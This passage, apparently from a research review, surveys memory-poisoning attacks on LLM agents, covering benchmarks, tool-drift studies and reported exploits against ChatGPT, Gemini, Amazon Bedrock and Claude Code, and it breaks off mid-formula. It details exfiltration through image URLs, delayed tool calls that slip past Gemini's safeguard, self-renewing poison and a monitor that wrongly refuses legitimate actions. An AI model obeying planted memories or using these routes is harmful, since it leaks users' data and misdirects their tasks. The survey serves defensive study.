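Related attacks exploit real successes or real dangers. According to *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), an attack called SkillPoison removes the limiting conditions from accounts of successful tasks, so the agent learns a skill that is harmful outside its original setting. The paper itself examines a security system that learns from attacks. The system correctly identifies a real attack but draws too broad a rule from it, and then refuses legitimate actions as well. Because the rule still blocks the original attack, a test that only repeated that attack would not reveal the problem.

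### The same effect without an attacker

Genuine memories can distort tool calls too. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do professional work for a user while their memory contains true facts about that user's private life. In one example, the agent's memory records that the user skims novels. When asked to merge a large product catalogue, the agent chooses a quick validation of the data when it should choose a comprehensive one.

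One study uses 105 scenarios built around five traits, including impatience, thrift and comfort with risk. Each scenario has one tool and tests which settings the agent chooses for it, whereas in MemMorph the agent chooses between tools. In the server example, a similar test would check whether the agent makes a backup before a shutdown, not whether it shuts the server down.

The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories of everyday life, and with memories that reflect the trait. They counted the share of important settings that changed from the value chosen without memories to a worse one. Calling this share r_n for neutral memories and r_b for biased ones, the drift is

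Δ = r_b − r_n

Across eight models, r_n was between 5% and 12%, and r_b between 38% and 83%. They were 7% and 50% for GPT-5.4, and 5.5% and 79.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier abstract of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift* on the ICML website covered seven models and measured the change differently, using a judge's score on a five-point scale.

The main tests gave the models the full memories, including the private context that showed they were irrelevant. Drift also occurred when Mem0 and two other memory systems selected what to keep. These systems often removed that context, so a habit the user had described as part of their leisure time became a general preference. The same kind of loss turns a claim in a supplier's email into a fact about the user.

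Dabas and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama-3.3-70B, whose internal states they could inspect. They compared the model's states when they used the system prompt to instruct it to favour a trait, such as thrift, with its states when they instructed it to do the opposite. The difference gave them a direction for each trait. Biased memories moved the model's states in the same direction, even though they contained no instructions. When the researchers pushed the states in the opposite direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. This is the most direct evidence here that a description of a user can affect a model much as a command does, though it comes from a single, fairly old model.

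These rates are for worst cases, because a language model wrote the scenarios and revised them over as many as four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the memories also used the same words as the tool's settings, which increased the drift. When the researchers paired the memories with different tasks that shared no such words, the effect was 85% as large in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large in GPT-5.4. Nobody yet knows how often ordinary memories cause drift in everyday use.

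Many real tools have settings that could drift in this way. The researchers used a language model to scan 6,062 publicly listed tools, and it flagged 10% as susceptible. They then tried to cause drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a memory about being relaxed about risk led the model to make a code repository public when it should have been private, which would have exposed code subject to health-privacy law.

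### Telling poisoning from ordinary misuse

A bad tool call does not show whether an attacker caused it. An agent that makes a private repository public may have recalled a planted claim that the company publishes all its code, or a real remark by the user about never locking the front door. Neither record contains a command, and the agent may give a reasonable-sounding explanation either way.

An investigator can test whether a particular record, m, affected the choice by running the same task many times with and without it:

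effect of m = π(t | s, M) − π(t | s, M without m)

A large difference shows that the record affected the agent's choice. But a genuine preference that the agent misapplied would also produce a large difference, so the test can't show whether the record was planted. To establish that, the investigator also has to find out where the record came from, and many memory stores don't keep that information.

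As with MINJA, knowing a record's origin may not show whether it was planted, because a real user supplied OEP's cases and the agent wrote the rule itself. A user who had been stranded by two storms might innocently tell the agent the same things and leave it with the same rule. The attacker and the innocent user differ only in their intention, which the memory store doesn't record.

For preventing harm, it is more useful to ask whether the record is true and whether it applies to the current task. A system that checks only relevance would let through MemMorph's false facts, such as the claim about the diagnostic tool, because they are relevant to the task. Checking only whether the user really said something would not exclude the remark about skimming novels, which is true but irrelevant to merging a catalogue.

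Dabas and colleagues warn that an attacker who can write to an agent's memory could also exploit drift, causing unsafe tool calls by planting personal preferences without any explicit instructions. A record that the user hates waiting contains nothing about servers or diagnostic tools, and it might even be true.

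## How long the influence lasts and how it spreads over many sessions

A planted record can keep affecting an agent in two ways. The retriever can return the original record in session after session, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. Or the agent can act on the record and the memory writer can save what it did as a new record, which they call propagation. Propagation also covers cases where a memory system rewrites a harmless record to include the attacker's content.

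### The invoice example over several sessions

Suppose the agent from the invoice example keeps working for the same user, and the memory writer saves a short summary of each invoice the agent sends.

| Session | User's request | Poisoned records retrieved | New poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the morning's email | None | A: the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a second address |
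| 2 | Help with a calendar | None | None |
| 3 | Send the March invoice | A | B: the agent sent the March invoice and forwarded a copy |
| 4 | Send the April invoice | A and B | C: the agent sent the April invoice and forwarded a copy |
| 5 | Send the May invoice, after the user has deleted A | B and C | D: the agent sent the May invoice and forwarded a copy |

In March the leak happens only because the false preference is still in memory. In April the agent sees both the false preference and an example of itself following it. By May the false preference is gone, but the agent may still forward the invoice because its own records show that this is how it sends invoices. Records B and C are true, so a search for false statements would not find them. If the agent had ignored record A in March, it would have had no forwarded invoice to record.

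Yang and colleagues turn this into three measures. For each later session t, let o_t be 1 if the retriever returns an original poisoned record and 0 if not, and let d_t be 1 if it returns a derived one. If N_R sessions retrieve any poison at all, then

persistence only = (1/N_R) Σ o_t (1 − d_t)

propagation only = (1/N_R) Σ (1 − o_t) d_t

both = (1/N_R) Σ o_t d_t

In the table, the March, April and May sessions each fall into a different category, so each share is one third.

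### One planted observation, followed for up to 60 sessions

MemoryDojo applies these measures to agents that complete long series of tasks. Yang and colleagues took tasks in four domains (office work, travel, banking and Slack) from AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection, and joined them into 155 sequences called trajectories. Each task is one session, and all sessions in a trajectory share one memory store. Of these trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and have 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four domains and have 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 are the same mixed trajectories, run after the agent's memory has been filled with ordinary conversations.

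In the main tests, the researchers added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, and the attacker did nothing more after that. Each domain had its own goal for the attack, such as sending a particular email, recommending a certain hotel or transferring $10 to an outside account.

The study compared five open-source memory systems. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links related notes. Graphiti extracts facts about how people and things are related and stores them in a graph. Letta keeps searchable archives and a block of "core" memory that is always in the context. Mem0 extracts short facts. Memora stores facts together with the full sessions they came from and can return both.

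Later-task reach is the share of tasks after the planting session in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim. It equals the retrieval rate multiplied by the use rate. The retrieval rate has the same denominator as later-task reach, so it includes tasks in runs where the memory system never stored the poison. Runs affected is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the aim in at least one later session. Immediate success covers only the session in which the agent reads the attacker's text.

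These are the results for plain, unoptimised poison in single-domain runs, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model:

| Memory system | Write rate | Immediate success | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Later-task reach | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 25.3% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 23.1% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 24.2% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
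| Mem0 | 60.8% | 21.0% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 23.1% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, revise the attacker's text separately for each memory system. It tried out drafts on practice tasks with different tools and learned where each draft had failed. The results for the optimised text were:

| Memory system | Write rate | Immediate success | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Later-task reach | Runs affected |
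|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 19.4% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 4.3% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 25.8% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 24.7% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems stored nearly all the poison but differed widely in how often they returned it. Graphiti keeps the text of each session but returns only the relations it extracted. In one banking run, it stored the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include that text. In Memora, a search that matches a harmless fact may also return the full session linked to that fact, including any poison in it.

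Each run started with an empty store, which made the poisoned note easier to retrieve. A-MEM saves one note per session and returns up to five, and about 58% of later tasks in the single-domain runs came within five sessions of the planting. For those tasks, the store held at most five notes, so other notes had little or no chance of displacing the poisoned one.

When the researchers instead planted the optimised text halfway through each run, later-task reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7% in Letta, from 44.0% to 31.9% in A-MEM, from 29.8% to 23.4% in Memora and from 9.3% to 4.5% in Graphiti. In Mem0 it rose from 21.0% to 25.0%.

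### Immediate success and later reach

In all five systems, immediate success exceeded later-task reach when the poison was unoptimised, but optimising it reversed this. In Mem0, for example, optimising the text cut immediate success from 21.0% to 9.7% but raised later-task reach from 7.9% to 21.0%. In a test that stopped after the first session, the optimised text would have looked like the weaker attack, even though it was more harmful.

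The reversal arose partly because the researchers optimised for later-task reach, not immediate success. They selected the draft with the highest reach in practice runs, provided the agent still completed enough of its ordinary tasks.

Whether immediate success exceeds later-task reach also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tested the same optimised texts on three other models. With GPT-5.4-mini, immediate success was higher in all five memory systems, and the gap was largest in Mem0 (64.5% against 2.0%). Later-task reach was higher in three of the five systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in two with GLM-5.3-Flash. The texts were optimised for GPT-5.6-Luna, so they may have suited that model best.

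For unoptimised poison, the comparison also changes when made per run instead of per task, because each run has one planting session but several later tasks in which the record can cause harm. In A-MEM, the attack worked immediately in 25.3% of runs and in at least one later task in 45.7%. Later harm also affected more runs than immediate harm in Memora and, by a small margin, in Graphiti. In Letta and Mem0, immediate harm was more common.

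### What the evidence on propagation shows

Yang and colleagues found both persistence and propagation in all five systems. Among sessions that retrieved any poison, derived records were present in 18% to 40% with unoptimised poison and 37% to 63% with optimised poison. The original record was usually present too. Derived records appeared without it in 1% to 8% of these sessions with unoptimised poison and 1% to 18% with optimised poison.

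The researchers suggest that several poisoned records may be more persuasive than one because they make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement. This is consistent with the rise in both the use rate and the share of sessions with derived records after optimisation. But an agent that follows the attacker more often also gives the memory writer more harmful actions to record, so there would be more derived records even if they had no effect of their own. Researchers could test whether they have an effect by deleting them during some runs and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

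The benchmark may understate how much poison spreads in some real systems. When a session ends, the program passes the memory system the user's request, the agent's messages and the tool results, but not the memories the retriever supplied. A system that saved the whole prompt could store another copy of the poison each time the retriever supplied it, even if the agent ignored it. The benchmark may also overcount poison, because the language model that judged the records included fragments of the attacker's text, some of which may have been too incomplete to affect anything.

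### Other kinds of task, and greater distance

Influence was much weaker when the agent moved to tasks outside the attack's target domain. In the mixed trajectories, the researchers ran each sequence four times, once with each domain's attack aim. These runs appear to use the optimised text, because Letta's use rate on tasks in the target domain was 65.9%, close to its rate with optimised poison above. With Memora, poison was in context for 84.0% of tasks in the target domain, and the agent acted on it in 28.6% of those cases. For tasks in other domains, the figures were 71.2% and 4.5%. The drop outside the target domain came mainly from the agent acting less often on the poison it retrieved.

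In A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, later-task reach was also lower after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten sessions after the planting. In Letta, it stayed at around 15% throughout, and the retrieval rate stayed above 50%. Yang and colleagues connect this to Letta's core memory, which enters the context on every task.

The estimates for the greatest distances rest on few trajectories, since only six of the 31 mixed sequences include a session more than 30 tasks after the planting. Some of the apparent decline could therefore be due to which tasks those six contain. Distance is also counted in sessions, not days, so an agent could cover the whole range in one afternoon by handling 60 tasks.

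### After about 50 benign sessions

In the last set of runs, the researchers loaded a history of ordinary conversations, averaging 48 sessions and about 500 messages, before planting anything. They then used the same tasks as in the mixed trajectories, so the two sets of runs differ mainly in what the agent already remembered.

| Memory system | Reach, tasks in target domain | Reach, other tasks | Reach, all later tasks | Reach, all later tasks after history | Runs affected | Runs affected after history |
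|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Write rates hardly changed, but the retrieval rate fell from 70.0% to 38.0% in A-MEM and from 74.4% to 44.2% in Memora. When the poisoned record was retrieved, the agent in both systems used it about as often as before. The histories came from a general chat benchmark and included subjects such as documentaries on Netflix, so few of them could have closely matched a banking request. They seem to have lowered retrieval because the poisoned record could no longer reach the context just by being one of the few records in the store.

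Adding a history changed Letta's results the most. Its later-task reach fell from the highest of the systems tested to zero, and its retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence how Letta summarises new information and which information it promotes to its core block. Poisoned content in the core block appears in every prompt, while content in the archives appears only if it is retrieved over other memories.

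Other tests also found that benign records weaken an attack, including the re-test of MINJA by Sunil and colleagues and MemMorph's test with a store of 2,000 records. But MemoryDojo's success rates of 0% to 5.3% are much lower than PipePoison's, which were 49% or more after 100 further sessions. The main reason is probably that each PipePoison test ended with a request on the topic the attacker had prepared for, whereas MemoryDojo counts every later task, relevant or not. PipePoison's figures are therefore a better estimate of how often an attack succeeds on the next relevant task, while MemoryDojo's are better for an agent's whole workload. MemoryDojo's attacks also have aims that are unrelated to most tasks, such as making an unexplained $10 transfer when the user asks for a list of payments. A false preference that fits the task, like the one about invoices, might succeed more often.

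### From a rate per task to a rate per run

A rate of about 5% per task sounds low, but the agent faces many tasks. In the runs with a history, Memora's later-task reach was 5.32%, and an average run had about 21 tasks after the planting. If every task carried the same independent risk and every run were equally long, the chance of at least one harmful task would be

1 − (1 − 0.0532)^21 ≈ 0.68

The attack actually affected 45.16% of runs, or 56 of 124. Two things account for the difference.

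The runs varied in length. With a 5.32% chance of harm on each later task, a run of 5 sessions has 4 later tasks and about a 20% chance of harm, while a run of 60 sessions has 59 and about a 96% chance. Extra tasks add little risk to long runs because those runs are already likely to be affected, so the long runs don't make up for the short ones. Applying the formula to the actual mix of lengths and averaging the results gives 59% instead of 68%.

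The rest of the gap, about 14 percentage points, arises because harmful tasks were clustered in some runs. The 124 runs had about 2,600 later tasks, of which about 138 (5.32%) were harmful. These occurred in 56 runs, an average of 2.5 per affected run. If the tasks had been independent, the same 138 would have occurred in about 73 runs, an average of 1.9 each.

For the share of affected runs to fall, some runs must be more vulnerable than others, or one harmful task must make another in the same run more likely, as propagation would. A run might be more vulnerable because the attacker's goal is easier to achieve or because Memora stored the poison in a form that is easy to find. The published averages don't show how much each of these factors contributes. Differences in risk between tasks within a run would raise the share instead. Two tasks with a 50% risk each give a 75% chance of at least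 one harm, but if one task is certain to cause harm and the other cannot, the chance is 100% with the same average risk.

Clustering was more extreme in Letta's single-domain runs. With unoptimised poison, the attack affected 16.7% of runs and 15.3% of later tasks. If the affected runs were of typical length, the agent must have carried out the attacker's aim in nearly all of their later tasks. Two users' agents could therefore read the same poisoned page, and one might never act on it while the other did so almost every time.

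### Poison that renews itself

In MemoryDojo, planted content spreads as a side effect of the agent's work. *Zombie Agents* describes an attack designed to spread it. The stored text directs the agent back to the attacker's web page during later tasks, so the agent rereads the malicious content and the memory system saves it again.

This matters most for sliding-window memory, which drops the oldest text when it runs out of room, so ordinary planted text disappears once enough new text arrives. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent first completed three tasks that led it to the attacker's page and then 20 unrelated ones. Text from ordinary injections eventually disappeared from memory in every run, while the self-renewing text stayed throughout.

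A memory that searches by meaning doesn't remove old entries, but the agent may never retrieve the poisoned text during an unrelated task. The attacker therefore worded the text to resemble many common subjects. The store of 3,000 entries ended up with about 240 copies of the malicious text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 records, about 23 were malicious, although malicious copies made up only around 8% of the store.

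These experiments provide weaker evidence about a single exposure than the paper's conclusions suggest. Before the retrieval test, the agent completed 300 tasks that led it to the attacker's page. The 240 copies amount to fewer than one per visit, so repeated planting could account for most of them even if no record multiplied. The sliding-window result is better evidence of renewal. Unlike the records in the invoice example, though, that loop works only while the attacker's page is online and the agent can open it.

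Rewriting memories also weakened the attack. It succeeded about 77% of the time when the system stored the raw history, about 12% when the agent stored its reflections on each task, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. The paper rejects this reduction as a defence because even a low success rate could leave a malicious action in memory as a permanent rule.

### Influence that builds up from several records

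An attacker can also plant several records that together have an effect none has alone. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, includes this kind of memory poisoning. In one example, an email, a code comment and a product page each contain a hidden note about the user. According to the notes, the user has automated uploads before, prefers to script them, and keeps private files separate from those meant for publication. Later the user asks the agent to post every line of a file on social media. The agent would normally check the file for private information, but with these notes in memory it treats the check as unnecessary and posts the user's social security number.

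The attacker had up to 12 turns to succeed and could revise the text along the way. The table compares the results with those for task injection, in which text planted in tool results leads the agent to do an extra task during its current work.

| Model | Memory poisoning | Task injection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 34.6% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 0% |
| Qwen-3 | 48.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.3% | 21.5% |
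| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 43.1% |

The three models that best resisted task injection were all more vulnerable to memory poisoning, while the other three showed the opposite pattern. A low rate for immediate injection therefore does not reliably predict how a model will handle poisoned memories. However, the two attacks used different tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable.

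It is unclear how much of the memory-poisoning rate is due to memory. Jiang and colleagues checked that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, refused the harmful tasks, but that does not show how often the other models would have carried them out with clean memories. They also did not vary the number of sessions between planting the content and its use, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts.

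Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated attack trajectories against agents with memory, covering chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, one of them reports that slow-drift and trigger attacks could get past checks of individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions. The article gives the example of an employee whose notebook contains a false note that a certain person's requests are already approved. The employee works normally until that person asks for something.

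In some attacks, the danger signs in the agent's behaviour weakened from one stage to the next before the attack developed. A monitor that cleared an agent after a few quiet sessions could miss such an attack. The researchers recommend testing the whole sequence of interactions, as MemoryDojo does.

The Conversation article gives no success rates, so it does not show how many of the 2,614 attacks a step-by-step check would have missed. Simulations also cannot show how common these attacks are in practice, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), which says the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access.

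## What has been shown in deployed products and seen in real attacks

Security researchers have planted memories in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Code and an agent built on Amazon's platform, and ordinary companies have tried to plant them in real users' assistants. No one who reported these cases identified anyone harmed by a planted memory.

### ChatGPT, 2024

In September 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger described an early attack of this kind in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. It worked on the ChatGPT app for macOS. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page that contained the attacker's instructions. These led ChatGPT to use its memory tool to save an instruction to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker. ChatGPT loaded its saved memories into every new conversation, so it kept leaking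 data in later chats.

ChatGPT leaked the user's text without needing a tool call. Its replies included an image hosted on the attacker's server, with the user's text in the image's web address. When the app loaded the image, the server received the text. The image could be invisible, so the user had little chance of noticing.

Rehberger reported this way of leaking data in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory feature. That December, OpenAI added a check for unsafe addresses to the web version, but its phone apps and later the macOS app lacked effective protection. In May 2024 he reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration that combined a planted memory with the data leak. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

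The fix blocked the data leak, but a web page could still get ChatGPT to save whatever the attacker wanted to memory, including a false fact that would change its answers without sending data anywhere.

Later demonstrations on ChatGPT also combined memory with data theft. In Radware's *ZombieAgent* (unrelated to the *Zombie Agents* paper), the user shares a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file end up in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task, which in the demonstration was to leak sensitive data, before it answers each later question. In *HackedGPT*, the security company Tenable included persistence among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques it found in ChatGPT, and warned that attackers could also steal private information from users' memories.

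### Gemini, February 2025

Google had partly protected Gemini against such attacks by generally preventing it from calling sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it processed untrusted content. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger bypassed this by delaying the memory write until the user's next reply. He asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. When he answered a harmless-looking question at the end of the summary, Gemini saved several false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. MPBench later tested this variant as a command that waits for a "yes".

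The only tool call was the one that saved the memory. Rehberger tested the effect by asking Gemini about his age, so the demonstration covered Gemini's answers but not actions it might take on his behalf.

Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. These ratings had some basis, since the user must open a malicious document and keep chatting, and Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it uses the memory tool. Rehberger accepted that the attack relies partly on tricking the user, but argued that it could still seriously affect an individual. Google left open whether it would fix the problem, and Rehberger's post reports no fix.

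### A later tool call on Amazon Bedrock

The clearest example of a planted memory causing a harmful tool call is in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to create their own agents. The assistant could book, look up and cancel trips, and read web pages.

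When a session ends, Bedrock uses a model to summarise the user's goals and the agent's actions. It adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days. In the demonstration, an attacker persuaded a user to give the agent a link to a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page imitated the format of the summarising prompt so that the model would treat it as part of its instructions. The resulting summary included the attacker's instructions under an invented heading.

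The first session looked normal because the hidden text targeted the summary and had nothing to do with the user's question. Several days later, the user returned to book a flight. After making the booking, the agent called its web-reading tool with a URL that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the booking details, while the user saw only a confirmation.

Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in Bedrock and reports no change to the platform. Amazon said customers can easily prevent the attack by switching on Bedrock Guardrails, a filter with a setting for prompt attacks. The researchers had left Guardrails off, so their demonstration shows what can happen when a developer enables memory without the filter, but does not test Amazon's claim. The attack would also have harmed only one user, because the assistant kept a separate memory for each.

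### MemoryTrap and Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes in files on the user's computer. In the version Cisco researchers tested, the program loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so the model treated them as standing instructions.

The attack began when the user asked Claude Code to set up a code repository. Claude Code offered to install the packages the project required, and the user agreed. An installation script then overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. The script also changed the agent's settings so that the attacker's text would enter the context before each prompt, and turned automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it.

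Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a certain phrase, which Claude Code followed each time. They then planted insecure coding practices worded as project requirements. When they asked where to store an API key, a password that lets one program use another, the agent recommended putting it directly in the source code that developers share, gave no warning, and offered to create the files. The agent had only given bad advice at that point, but it would have acted on that advice if a user had accepted the offer.

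In this attack, unlike most others described so far, a script wrote the records directly, without the agent deciding to save anything. As with MemoryGraft, an attacker who can already run code on the machine gains little by altering the memory, except influence over the developer's future code, including in other projects.

Anthropic's position supports part of this objection. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, that scripts running as the user may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. It nevertheless removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. This change gives a poisoned memory less authority, but a script can presumably still write one.

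In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler calls the attack MemoryTrap and says it has been fixed. He warns that a poisoned memory could spread to other users and to subagents, helper agents that work on part of a task. Cisco's post describes the poisoned memory persisting across one user's sessions and projects, so for this attack, spread between users remains a prediction.

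### Trials on live chat products

Demonstrations like these show that an attack can work, but a researcher who publishes one successful example may have tried many times. In the sleeper memory study, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 25 cases by hand on each of three public web interfaces and counted how many succeeded. ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 with extended thinking) and Claude (Sonnet 4.6) each stored the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi-K2.6 stored it in 22.

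These figures do not measure how often agents store planted goals in general, because the researchers chose the cases from attacks that had already succeeded. In the study's controlled tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored planted goals about an agent's actions. On the live site, it stored every such goal in the sample, and the only goal it did not store was about speech or belief. If these attacks had already worked on Sonnet, the live trial shows that success in the laboratory usually carried over to the real product. It provides no information about the many goals that Sonnet had declined to store.

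The sample is also small. Even if the 25 cases were a random sample of successful attacks, 24 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 99.9%. The trials also counted memories written, so they don't measure how often the products would later have retrieved those memories or acted on them.

### Companies planting recommendations

The best evidence of attempts on real users comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in industries such as finance, health, legal services and software.

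Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Some companies, including one that sold security products, added an instruction to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them in future. Some also tried to save whole passages of advertising, including product features, in the assistant's memory.

Unlike the request in the invoice email, this one arrives in the user's own message box, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as an explicit request from the user. A record of where the memory came from would probably also list the user as the source, even though the user only wanted a summary.

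Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a package called CiteMET that supplies ready-made code for such buttons. CiteMET's promoters describe the technique as a way to get websites cited more often in AI answers. Every case involved a real business, and the researchers found no criminal groups. The researchers compare the practice to adware and to manipulating search engine rankings.

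The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft used a fictional website to show that clicking a button could add the site to an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source, but it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its scenarios about investments, child safety and a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider are invented.

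Microsoft considers the technique already widespread. The number of companies involved and the availability of free tools support this for marketing. A count of prompts in email could understate the technique's use because it misses website buttons, which are not sent by email, or overstate it because it includes links that nobody clicked. The prompts were also meant to influence recommendations, so they are weak evidence that anyone is using planted memories to make agents send money or leak files.

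Microsoft says it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The links it found could also target ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, whose makers would need to add their own protections.

### Malicious packages in the TrapDoor campaign

Criminals have used the same route that Cisco's researchers used to reach Claude Code. In May 2026, attackers began publishing malicious packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the public libraries of code for JavaScript, Python and Rust. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the campaign, known as TrapDoor, involved more than 34 packages in over 384 versions. Socket, a software security company, said the campaign targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers and the packages were designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

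A package that runs code on a developer's computer could also rewrite a coding agent's memory or instruction files, as Cisco's script did. But the theft that Socket describes doesn't depend on an agent's memory. TrapDoor is good evidence that attackers use poisoned packages against developers who are likely to have a coding agent, but not that planted instructions changed what those agents did in later sessions.

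### Why confirmed harm is missing

Press coverage can make the threat sound better established than it is. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, published in August 2026, describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, not a real incident. An assistant reads hidden text on a travel page and saves a false claim about the official emergency booking service. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that service. The scenario illustrates the threat model that Faizan set out for Forcepoint in *Beyond Prompt Injection*.

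TechRadar also says that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but acknowledges that the attacks' effectiveness in realistic deployments remains understudied. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a November feature for ITPro, O'Flaherty (2026) says researchers are warning about the technique. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains to her how the attack could work but gives no example of it working.

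The lack of confirmed victims could mean that few attackers have tried this, since criminals who can already trick an agent into sending a file today have little reason to wait for a later session. It could also mean that attacks go undetected. Someone who receives a biased recommendation may never suspect the assistant's memory, and an investigator who does may be unable to trace the record to its source. These reports do not show which explanation is correct.

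### How OWASP and MITRE classify the threat

Two widely used security references treat memory poisoning as a distinct threat. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of major software risks, which includes it as ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning". A co-lead of that entry writes in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* that it concerns agents that carry untrusted input forward instead of processing it only once, and gives MemoryTrap as the main example.

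MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, divides the same kind of attack into steps. Microsoft classifies the prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons under two ATLAS entries. AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection", covers getting the assistant to follow the instruction, and Microsoft lists it under the tactic "Execution". AML.T0080.000, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", covers the saved record that influences later sessions. Microsoft lists it under "Persistence", the term security teams also use for malware that survives a restart. This classification is consistent with the argument by Xie and colleagues that an injection and the memory it leaves behind are parts of one attack. Having two entries also lets an investigator record that an assistant followed the instruction but saved nothing.

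## Defences that screen what is stored and recalled

A screen checks a piece of text and either blocks it or lets it through. An agent's developer can place one at three points between the planted text and the later action: before the agent reads a document or email, before the memory writer saves a record, and before a recalled record enters the context. Spam filters work the same way, but poisoned memory is harder to screen because the planted text can look just like the text the agent is supposed to remember.

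### What a screen can check at each point

A screen can check a document for commands, hidden text or phrases typical of known attacks before the agent reads it. This is the earliest chance to stop an attack, but at that point nobody can tell which parts of the document the agent will save.

Before a record is saved, a screen can check its content, its source, and whether it contradicts anything already in the store. But the memory writer may already have reworded the text and removed the command that would have shown it was planted.

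A screen that runs at recall can also use the user's current request. It can check whether a record is relevant to that request and whether it agrees with the other records retrieved. However, a record planted for that kind of request will pass the relevance check.

A screen would find almost nothing suspicious in the invoice email at any of these points. The record the memory writer makes from it is fluent, relevant to the next invoice and, unless the user has said otherwise, consistent with everything else in the store. To reject the record, a screen needs outside information, such as the record's source or an answer from the user.

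### False positives when poison is rare

A false positive is a harmless item that a screen flags as poisoned. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the detection rate, d, is the share of poisoned items that it flags. If a share b of all items is poisoned, the share of flagged items that really are poisoned is

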